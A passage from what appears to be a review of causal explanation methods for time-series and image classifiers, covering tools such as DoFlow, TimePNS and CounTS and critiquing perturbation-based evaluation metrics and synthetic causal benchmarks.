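In the two-reading example, the second condition requires a score of zero for $X_1$ because the output is $X_2$. Causal Shapley values give $X_1$ a score of 0.8 or 1.6. The zero and nonzero scores can both be right, since the condition concerns direct effects and causal Shapley values include indirect ones.

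The paper tests existing methods on three small models:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

For the first two models, $X_2 = \delta X_1 + \text{noise}$. For the third, $X_2 = \delta X_1$ without noise, so the bracket is always zero and $f_3$ gives the same output as $f_1$ on all real data. Under the paper's conditions, $X_1$ should score zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above zero under $f_2$. TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt SHAP to sequences.

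| Score of $X_1$ | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradients, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, two versions | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

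The paper has little evidence for preferring FIT, WinIT and Dynamask. FIT and WinIT miss the real direct effect in $f_2$, and a method that always outputs zero would get the same results. Dynamask passes all three tests only because its 0.01 under $f_2$ counts as a detection, while TS-MULE's 0.01 under $f_1$ counts as a failure. Differences this small could easily come from random sampling.

The results also contradict the paper's theorem about SHAP, which states that both independent draws and conditional sampling give credit to $X_1$ under $f_1$. Only conditional sampling does, as Janzing and colleagues' example of two equal inputs showed. KernelSHAP, which uses independent draws, correctly gives $X_1$ a score of 0.00.

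The confusion seems to come from the formula the paper uses to represent all these methods, the average size of $\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_1] - \mathbb{E}[f]$. Despite the word "marginal" in the title, this is conditional sampling with only $X_1$ known. The formula does have the weakness the paper describes. With $\delta = 0.8$, a model that returns $X_2$ has an expected output of $0.8x$ when $X_1 = x$, and a model that returns $X_2 - 1.6X_1$ has an expected output of $-0.8x$. These outputs have the same size, so the formula cannot distinguish a model that ignores $X_1$ from one that relies on it heavily.

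#### When each reading determines the other

The third model raises a problem for the conditions. Suppose $X_2 = 0.8X_1$ in every series and the model returns $X_2$. Either variable then determines the output, so once we know one, the other adds no information. Read literally, the second condition therefore gives both a score of zero and leaves nothing to explain the output. The paper nevertheless draws an arrow from $X_2$ to the forecast and none from $X_1$.

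The first condition cannot justify that arrow either. A model that returns $0.8X_1$ gives the same output as this one on all real data, so the condition requires the same scores for both models, even though they use different readings. The same ambiguity arose for CALIME when a child column was always twice its parent.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the user. If the first sensor fails and reports 0 while the second still works, the forecast of $f_3$ changes but that of $f_1$ does not, so an engineer has good reason to want different explanations for the two models. The engineer could have seen this risk from the gradient scores of 0.25 under $f_3$, which the paper counts as errors. The paper's proposed check for real data also supports distinguishing the two models. If an explanation shows no arrow from an input, changing that input while holding the others fixed should not affect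 the forecast. Under $f_3$, changing $X_1$ this way does affect it.

Real series usually contain some noise, so neither reading fully determines the other, but with a correlation of 0.95 or more between neighbours, the two carry nearly the same information. The paper proposes reporting a separate number for each combination of input channel, target channel and delay instead of one score per reading. It leaves open how to compute numbers that satisfy both conditions.

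### Replaying a series with a known graph

To compute total effects, an explainer needs a way to replay the series after a change. *DoFlow* (Wu, Xie and Qiu, 2025) provides one for forecasting. It takes a causal graph over the channels, in which each channel depends on its own past, the past of its direct causes and fresh noise. For each channel it trains a continuous normalizing flow, a network that turns readings into Gaussian noise and can run in reverse to turn noise into readings.

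For a counterfactual, the tool goes through the series one step at a time:

1. If the user has set a channel at this step, it uses the chosen value.
2. Otherwise it converts the observed reading into noise, given the history that really happened.
3. It converts the same noise back into a reading, given the altered history.
4. It adds the new reading to the altered history and moves on.

In the two-reading example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a perfectly trained flow would convert $X_2 = 2.6$ into a noise value of 1.0. With $X_1$ at 0, it would then convert that noise value back into $X_2 = 1.0$. Wu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true counterfactual if training is exact, the noise is independent of the past, and a higher noise value always means a higher reading. The last assumption was hard to apply to images but is easier to accept here because each channel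 is a single number at each step.

They tested the tool on simulated systems, where the true counterfactual is available. The typical error was between .36 and .62 for forecasts after an intervention and between .11 and .19 for counterfactuals. The counterfactuals are more accurate because the noise can be inferred from the observed series, whereas it is unknown in an ordinary forecast. A standard recurrent network that they adapted to handle interventions had errors between .72 and 1.05. None of the networks they adapted for comparison could produce counterfactuals. On records from a hydropower plant, they gave the tool the turbine signals from a real outage, and it predicted the spikes that followed in the generator signals.

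A user can also intervene at several times. If a user fixes a patient's dose on both Monday and Tuesday, Tuesday's dose no longer depends on Monday's, so the combined effect is not just the sum of the two separate effects. An explanation should therefore state whether a change lasts for one step or persists.

DoFlow could serve as the sampler for an explainer, though it does not explain a black box itself. Someone could run a hospital's alarm program on the observed series and again on DoFlow's counterfactual, and the difference between the outputs would be the total effect of the change on the program's output. However, DoFlow requires a correct graph, no hidden common causes, and no influence between channels within the same step. The graph over channels must also have no loops, which rules out the heater and the thermostat, even though their loop disappears once each moment has its own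 node.

### Carrying a change through latent variables

In many signals the readings do not influence one another, so a graph over channels is the wrong place to carry a change forward. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, put the causal model one level deeper. Their method, TimePNS, assumes that a few latent variables evolve over time and generate the readings:

$$x_t = h(z_t), \qquad z_{t,i} = f_i\big(\text{earlier causes},\ \text{same-moment causes},\ \epsilon_{t,i}\big)$$

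Here $x_t$ stands for the readings at time $t$, $z_{t,i}$ for latent variable $i$ at that time, and $\epsilon_{t,i}$ for its noise.

Ma and colleagues want explanations that are necessary as well as sufficient. In their example, a heart attack raises the ST segment of the ECG trace in some leads and lowers it in the opposite leads. Either sign may be enough for a classifier to recognise the heart attack. But if the classifier relies mainly on the raised segments, masking the raised segments changes its answer, while masking the lowered ones does not.

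In the first stage of training, one network learns a mask that selects as few readings as possible while preserving the black box's output. Separately, an encoder learns to turn the series into latent variables, a decoder learns to turn them back, and further networks learn to recover each variable's noise. The second stage then measures necessity:

1. Encode the series and recover all the noise values.
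2. Set one latent variable at one time to a reference value.
3. Leave everything earlier unchanged, and compute how the other variables must change to keep their recovered noise the same.
4. Decode the result into a new series.
5. Run the black box on it and record how far the probability of the original class falls. A rise counts as zero.

Solving step 3 exactly would be slow, so TimePNS uses a linear approximation. If $\Delta z_{s,i}$ is the change in variable $i$ at time $s$, then

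$$\Delta z_{s,i} = -\frac{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} J^{(\ell)}_{ij}\,\Delta z_{s-\ell,j} + \sum_{j<i} J^{(0)}_{ij}\,\Delta z_{s,j}}{J^{(0)}_{ii}}$$

where $J^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ is the rate at which the recovered noise of variable $i$ changes with variable $j$, $\ell$ steps earlier. The first sum brings in changes from previous steps, and the second brings in changes from the same step.

If the two readings in the earlier example were latent variables, the recovered noise would be $z_2 - 0.8z_1$, so the two rates would be −0.8 for $z_1$ and 1 for $z_2$. Lowering $z_1$ by 2 then gives $\Delta z_2 = -(-0.8 \times -2)/1 = -1.6$, which is exact. The approximation can be far off when the relation is curved. If $z_2 = z_1^2 + \text{noise}$, lowering $z_1$ from 2 to 0 lowers $z_2$ by 4, but the formula gives a drop of 8.

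The necessity score is a total effect, since it includes everything that follows from the change. It also includes the decoder's errors, because step 5 compares the decoded series with the original one. Comparing the changed series with one decoded without the change would remove some of these errors, as it would for image generators.

#### From latent variables back to readings

TimePNS uses the necessity scores to train a gate, a small network that sets how much of each latent variable to keep at each time. The gated variables then help the first network produce a better mask over the readings. The final explanation is this mask, not a list of necessary latent variables, so carrying changes forward influences it only indirectly.

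The masks do not carry a change forward to later readings. TimePNS masks a reading by replacing it with a random draw from a normal distribution with the training mean and variance for that channel and time. It draws each replacement independently, although Ma and colleagues criticise direct edits to a series for breaking its links over time. They use "do" notation for both masks and latent changes, but a mask is an edit to the black box's input, while a latent change is an intervention in a model of the process behind the data.

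These two operations can give different answers in the heart-attack example, where the raised and lowered segments come from the same damaged muscle. If one latent variable represents the damage, changing it alters both segments, so its score cannot show which of them the classifier uses, whereas masking can. Latent variables could separate the two segments only if the encoder represented each segment by its own variable and neither variable influenced the other.

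Ma and colleagues tested TimePNS on artificial datasets where they knew which readings determine the class. TimeX and TimeX++ are recent methods that search for sufficient readings. The table shows areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | FreqShapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | .314 | .139 | .220 |
| WinIT | .281 | .167 | .507 |
| TimeX | .688 | .867 | .832 |
| TimeX++ | .666 | .896 | .829 |
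| TimePNS | .746 | .919 | .857 |

TimePNS scores highest on all three, though by only about .02 on the last two. On SeqComb-MV, its recall is .32, lower than TimeX's .39, so part of the gain comes from selecting fewer readings more precisely.

On three real datasets, removing the readings that TimePNS ranked highest reduced the classifier's performance more than removing those chosen by other methods. In one recording from the Epilepsy dataset, each method selected half of the time steps. Removing TimeX's selection lowered the classifier's confidence by .001, compared with .514 for TimeX++ and .740 for TimePNS. Ma and colleagues also looked at readings that only one of two methods ranked in its top quarter. The readings unique to TimePNS mattered more in five of six comparisons, but this test again used independent random fills.

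The second stage improved the results on all three real datasets. However, it added the necessity scores, the gate and further training all at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A more specific test would change one latent variable without letting the others respond, and check whether the explanations got worse.

The latent model also needs assumptions that Ma and colleagues do not test on the real datasets. The noise terms must be independent, so the latent variables cannot share a hidden common cause. Influence among the variables cannot run in a loop within a single time step, and effects cannot take longer than a chosen number of steps. The readings at time $t$ must depend only on the latent variables at time $t$, which fails for a glucose monitor that reports an average over the last few minutes. As with images, matching the learned variables to real causes rather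 than mixtures of them requires further conditions.

### Searching for a different series

The methods so far start with a change and determine its effect on the output. A counterfactual explanation in the looser sense works in the other direction, searching for a series that produces a desired output. *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (Yan and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a program that classifies a 60-year-old woman as awake from her breathing. The explanation should show how her breathing would have to differ for the program to output "deep sleep". Age affects both breathing and sleep, so a simple search may drift towards the breathing of a 50-year-old, which would not help her.

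Their model, CounTS, handles this by inferring two kinds of hidden common cause from the series and the prediction: one that stays constant, such as age, and one that varies over time. It then holds both fixed, written together as $u$, while it searches for

$$x^{cf} = \arg\max_{x'} \; p\big(Y_{x = x'}(u) = y^{cf}\big)$$

CounTS searches for the series $x'$ most likely to have produced the desired answer $y^{cf}$ for the same person. It makes the predictions itself, so it cannot explain an existing black-box model.

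CounTS follows the three steps of a counterfactual, but it does not carry a change forward in time. Its graph represents the entire input series as a single node, with no arrows from one reading to the next, so the evening's readings need not follow from the afternoon's. The search sets all the readings at once, so it finds what this report calls the direct effect of the whole series, with the person's hidden characteristics held fixed.

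Other methods of this type take even less account of causes. Chukwu and colleagues list 21 methods and classify only CounTS as causal. In a more recent survey, Schlegel and Seidl still name causal reasoning as a topic for future research.

Chukwu and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on four existing methods. They generated counterfactuals for heart traces and other signals, added random noise, and checked whether the classifier still gave the intended answer. On one set of heart traces, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two of the methods still did so when the noise had 0.4 times the spread of the signal. More than 65% of the original traces kept their correct label even at 1.2 times the spread. The counterfactuals are therefore fragile, a serious weakness in anything meant as advice. The experiment did not test whether carrying changes forward would make them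 less fragile, because none of the four methods does so.

Their more persuasive point is that patients can walk more or eat differently, but they cannot edit their heart trace. Chukwu and colleagues therefore distinguish the difficulty of changing an input from the difficulty of taking an action. In the two-reading example, the smallest edit that brings the output down to 1.0 lowers $X_2$ by 1.6 and leaves $X_1$ at 2. For that to happen, the noise would have to have been −0.6 instead of 1.0, which nobody can control. Someone who controls only $X_1$ would have to lower it by 2, and if a hidden cause drives both readings, lowering $X_1$ would achieve nothing.

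## Testing the explanations

In the main comparison with LIME, CALIME had higher fidelity on every table, and its neighbours were closer to real rows. Neither result shows that its explanations are more accurate. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and CALIME co-developer Guidotti (2026) argue in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that fidelity measures how well an explanation reproduces a model's output, and that explanations with similar fidelity can give conflicting accounts of how the model works.

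### Fidelity depends on the neighbourhood

Each $R^2$ comes from the method's own neighbourhood, which can distort comparisons. Suppose a black box has one input and returns $x^2$, and we explain its output at $x = 1$ with neighbours drawn evenly from $1 - w$ to $1 + w$. The best straight line has a slope of 2 for any width, so the explanation never changes, but its fidelity is

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + w^2/15}$$

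Fidelity is about .94 for $w = 1$ and .63 for $w = 3$, so the same explanation scores much higher when a method samples the narrower interval.

A more regular neighbourhood can even give a worse explanation a better score. Suppose a program approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has both a diploma and a job.

| Neighbours | Surrogate | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations, equally often | −0.25 + 0.5 × diploma + 0.5 × job | .67 |
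| Only people with both or neither | diploma | 1 |

The second surrogate gives the job a weight of zero, although the program rejects everyone without a job. A sampler that recomputes the job column from the diploma column would produce exactly this neighbourhood.

Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood does not always help, because a smaller width shrinks the samples' weights without moving the samples closer to the input. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) found that at a very small width, LIME gave every column of a wine dataset a coefficient of zero. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) proposes comparing surrogates more fairly by measuring them all within the same fixed distance of the input. This removes the advantage of an easy neighbourhood, but someone still has to choose the shared neighbourhood. If it contains only people with either both a diploma and a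 job or neither, the misleading surrogate still scores 1.

### Plausible samples can be causally wrong

Plausibility scores compare the neighbours with real data. Cinquini and Guidotti measured the distance to the nearest real row, counted outliers, compared the distributions of the columns, and trained classifiers to tell real rows from generated ones. On three of the four tables, F-LIME, which has no causal graph, did better than CALIME on the last two measures.

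None of these measures detects a reversed causal arrow. A sampler that draws schooling first and then income can produce the same rows as one that draws income first and then schooling, so both get the same plausibility score, even though they give different results when a person's schooling is set by intervention. A correct intervention can also score badly if it produces an unusual case, such as when the applicant's income is set to 5,000.

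### Insertion and deletion

Images rarely come with a table of real alternatives, so researchers usually test the ranking of pixels. Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common tests in 2018. The deletion test replaces pixels with a fill, most important first, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. The insertion test starts from an image containing only the fill and restores the pixels in the same order. A good ranking should produce a small area under the confidence curve for deletion and a large one for insertion.

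Both tests also have the problem of choosing a fill. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the fill. They proved that the same is true of linear models. For example, if $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$, replacing an input with zero lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ seems more important. The first fill favours methods that multiply each weight by the input's value, and the second favours methods that report the weight alone.

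Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion, but Picard and colleagues do not consider it more reliable. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was far off-distribution, while most of the deletion score came from steps where the image was still fairly normal. They suspect that methods score well on insertion mainly by quickly making the image look normal again. None of the usual fills, including inpainting, both removed the information and kept the image on-distribution. They propose designing a fill for each classifier, using an image that produces no activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer. They report that this improves the trade-off between removing information and staying on-distribution.

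#### Does a low deletion score mean a good explanation?

Chockler and colleagues, who developed ReX, accept insertion as a quality measure but reject deletion. They argue that a low deletion score reflects how the model handles a type of image, not how good the explanation is. Their example is a photograph of a starfish with four separate regions, each sufficient for the label. ReX's map scored .97 on insertion, which is very good, but .32 on deletion, because the model keeps assigning the label until all four regions are damaged. A photograph of a bison with only one important region scored .10 on deletion.

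Suppose an image has four patches. If the classifier needs only patch 1, a perfect ranking brings the output to zero after one deletion. If either patch 1 or patch 2 is enough, a perfect ranking needs two deletions, so it gets a worse score although no ranking could do better.

This explains differences between images, but not between tools explaining the same classifier on the same images, since the number of sufficient regions is then the same. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses gradients, averaged .10 on deletion, against .34 for ReX. The gap may be because GradientSHAP's important pixels are scattered, so deleting them damages all the regions at once and creates a strange image. On insertion, ReX scored 1.11 and GradientSHAP .65. (The scores are relative to the confidence on the full image, so they can exceed 1.) Picard and colleagues found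 the insertion test to be mostly off-distribution, so ReX's lead there doesn't settle which tool describes the classifier better.

### A test based on inpainting

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, replace the fill with generated content. Instead of erasing the important region, they try to turn the image into the classifier's second choice:

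1. They keep only images whose second most likely class Stable Diffusion can draw well enough for the classifier to recognise. For ResNet-50, this left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
2. They mask the patches that the explanation ranks in the top 10%.
3. Stable Diffusion fills the mask, with the name of the second class as its prompt.
4. If the classifier does not switch to that class, the explanation scores zero. If it does, they compute a new explanation for that class. The score is the share of its important pixels that lie in the repainted area or already mattered for that class in the original image.
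5. They repeat this for larger masks, up to half of the image.

The prompt reduces a problem in LILI, whose inpainter sometimes painted the hidden object back in. It also excludes irrelevant label changes, such as a switch to "jigsaw puzzle" caused by black patches.

To compare their metric with older ones, Cohen and colleagues added a fake explanation that ranks pixels at random. A useful metric should separate real explanations from this one. The table shows the average gap between the two after they rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1.

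| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | .26 | .18 | .32 | .19 |
| Blur | .43 | .42 | .20 | .59 |
| Mean colour | .22 | .10 | .07 | .54 |
| Inpainting | .49 | .55 | .69 | .57 |

Inpainting gives the largest gap on the three convolutional networks and about the same gap as blur on the transformer. In a cropping test similar to the one used for LILI, most explanation methods scored nearly the same, except on the transformer.

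The metrics also ranked the methods differently. On convolutional networks, the older metrics ranked SmoothGrad first, while the inpainting metric ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and produces scattered maps. Cohen and colleagues then showed 22 people images for which the metrics ranked the maps differently and asked which map fitted the image and the prediction better. In 656 responses, the participants overwhelmingly chose the map that scored better on the inpainting metric.

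This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. As with the ratings of image segments, people may simply prefer compact maps that cover an object. The metric may also favor them, because Stable Diffusion can paint a new object into a compact region more easily than into scattered patches. If an explanation wrongly highlights an empty lawn beside a dog and the second class is "cat", the generator may paint a cat on the lawn. The classifier may then switch to "cat" even though its original prediction did not depend on the lawn. Cohen and colleagues mask at most half of the image because larger masks often led the generator to add another object, but a smaller mask could have the same effect.

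### Scores that differ by class

In time series, the same explanation method can pass a perturbation test for one class and fail it for another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, studied this with two neural networks, five explanation methods and four public datasets: two of engine noise, one of sensor readings from chip production, and one of household electricity use. They replaced readings in steps of 2% of the series, up to half of it, once with the most important readings first and once with the least important first. The degradation score is the average gap in confidence between the two orders:

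$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q_i^{\text{least first}} - q_i^{\text{most first}}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of the predicted class after step $i$, and $m$ is the number of steps. A positive score means the readings ranked as important mattered more.

The replacements were zeros, noise from a bell curve, random values from the range of the series, a local average, the original reading with its sign flipped, and the series turned upside down around its maximum. The team also tried nine fixed values from −2 to 2. Zeros and local averages often gave the highest scores, but these came mostly from one class.

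To expose this, Baer and colleagues subtract half the difference between the two classes' scores from the average score. When each class has the same number of series, the result is the worse class's score, and the other class's score can be calculated from it and the average. The table shows both scores for one explanation method, which covers readings and measures how the output changes. The test replaces readings with zeros, and the classifier is InceptionTime.

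| Dataset | Average score | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine noise) | .205 | −.001 | .411 |
| FordB (engine noise) | .103 | .015 | .191 |
| Wafer (chip production) | .278 | .016 | .540 |

On all three datasets, the test reveals almost nothing about explanations for one of the classes. Baer and colleagues suggest that the classifier associates the fill with a class, much as image classifiers associated black squares with crossword puzzles. If the classifier already associates zeros with class 0, replacing readings with zeros cannot move a series out of class 0, however good the explanation is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes a test that instead replaces readings with values from the average series of the class that is least like the predicted one, according to the model. This should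 move the output away from the predicted class, but averaging curves that are not aligned can produce a nearly flat line.

#### When the true positions are known

The first study could not rule out that the explanations really were worse for one class. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues therefore generated series of 150 readings in which they knew where the classes differed. Each series was random noise with one pattern added at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. The pattern was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0, which gave eight datasets. They tested three explanation methods on two networks, with zeros and random noise as fills.

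They then compared the degradation score with a direct measure of how well the highest-scoring readings matched the pattern's position. The direct measure was higher for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 on six. For single series, the average correlation between the two measures ranged from −.18 to .29, depending on the dataset and class. For waves of different strength, using ResNet and the covering method, explanations for class 1 matched the position much better than those for class 0 (.68 against .31) but scored lower on the zero-fill test (.23 against .56).

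The perturbation test may still be right, because the true position of a pattern is a fact about the data, and the classifier may not use the whole pattern. A network could distinguish a wave of 30 readings from one of 60 using only the point where the shorter wave stops, or the plain noise after it. An accurate explanation would then leave out most of the marked region. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that models may rely on such sparse clues, so neither measure is conclusive here.

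### What a decisive test needs

For a better test, the tester must know both how the data arose and how the black box uses them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that no one can define a correct explanation in advance for an ordinary image, because the network may rely on the background. Its test images contain simple shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so it is reasonable to assume, though not certain, that a network uses only the shape.

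Writing the black box by hand removes this uncertainty, but it suits only methods that rely on inputs and outputs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead train a real model on data whose parts they can remove cleanly. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds in which a program can redraw a bird without its wings. The true importance of part $S_j$ is then

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

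where $x \setminus S_j$ is the input without that part. They extend this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in nine common explanation methods. The formula has a gap, however. If either the beak or the wings are enough to recognise a species, removing one at a time changes nothing, and both get a true importance of zero.

The formula also measures only direct effects, because removing the wings leaves the rest of the bird as it was. To test a causal method, the tester needs separate answers for direct and total effects. For example, a black box could compute $0.5X_1 + X_2$ from the earlier readings, $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = 2.6$. Two processes produce the same data. In one, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, and in the other, a hidden cause drives both. The table shows how the output should change if someone sets $X_1$ to 0.

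| Answer | $X_1$ influences $X_2$ | A hidden cause drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total effect | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| Correlation mistaken for an effect | −2.6 | −2.6 |

One process would not be enough, because the last two rows agree in the first column. Methods that infer the graph from the data, such as CALIME, receive the same data from both processes, so they must give the same answer and cannot get the total effect right in both cases. The conditions proposed for time series, which require a score of zero for a purely indirect influence, can check only the first row.

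### Generators with a known causal model

*DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) provides suitable data for time series. The program draws random causal models with 3 to 10 variables and delays of up to three steps, simulates a series from each, and simulates it again with an intervention. The intervention can fix a variable at one value, shift it, or make it follow a curve over time.

They have published four collections. The first has about 10,800 series from eight small causal structures. In one structure, a common cause makes a treatment and an outcome correlate although the treatment has no effect, as in the right-hand column above. Another structure hides the common cause. The second collection switches between regimes, the third places interventions in continuous time, and the fourth has 100,000 varied series for training models.

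DoTime tests predictions of what an intervention does, so anyone using it to test explanations has to add a black box. The total effect is the difference between the black box's outputs on the series with and without the intervention. For the direct effect, the tester changes only the treated readings and leaves the rest as observed. Comparing the two versions of a single series works only in the continuous-time collection, where both share the same noise. In the other three collections, the second version has new noise, so only averages over many series are informative. Users also need to filter the largest collection, because the program replaced 28.7% of its series with zeros after they grew out of control.

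The closest counterpart for images is SCAR, from *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026). SCAR generates realistic brain scans and directly controls the volume of individual regions, so variables outside the image, such as a patient's characteristics, have known effects on the scan. The paper uses these scans to test five causal discovery methods, not explanations. To test an explanation, a researcher could add a black box that measures one region, change a variable that influences that region, and compare the explanation with the known result. For tables, *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator that randomly samples causal models and provides correct answers to questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals.

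### From synthetic to real data

A method that fails on synthetic data has a clear defect, but success is harder to interpret. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) notes that synthetic data satisfy strict assumptions by design, such as having no hidden common causes, and that many tests generate data from the same type of equation that the method fits. DoTime is broader, but it has no hidden causes with a trend or seasonal cycle, which are common in sales and hospital admissions.

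Thumm and colleagues tested a forecasting model, trained only on synthetic series of this kind, on two real systems. In a small wind tunnel, its error after an intervention was 48% lower than the error from repeating the last reading. However, it predicted nearly the same level every time, and its forecasts correlated only .12 on average with the real fluctuations. For blood levels of the drug warfarin, four of five training runs produced correlations between .72 and .89, and the fifth produced about −.87. The average error was almost the same as from repeating the last reading.

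The wind tunnel belongs to a set of laboratory devices that also includes a light tunnel with a camera. Researchers can set the colour of the light and the angles of two polarising filters, so they know what caused each photograph. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) also describes a simulator for this tunnel, a neural network trained on 108,900 of its images. The simulated images lack the camera's noise and blur the fine reflections on the filter frames. If a classifier had learned to use those reflections, an explainer could pass every test on the simulated images and still miss the reflections in the real ones.
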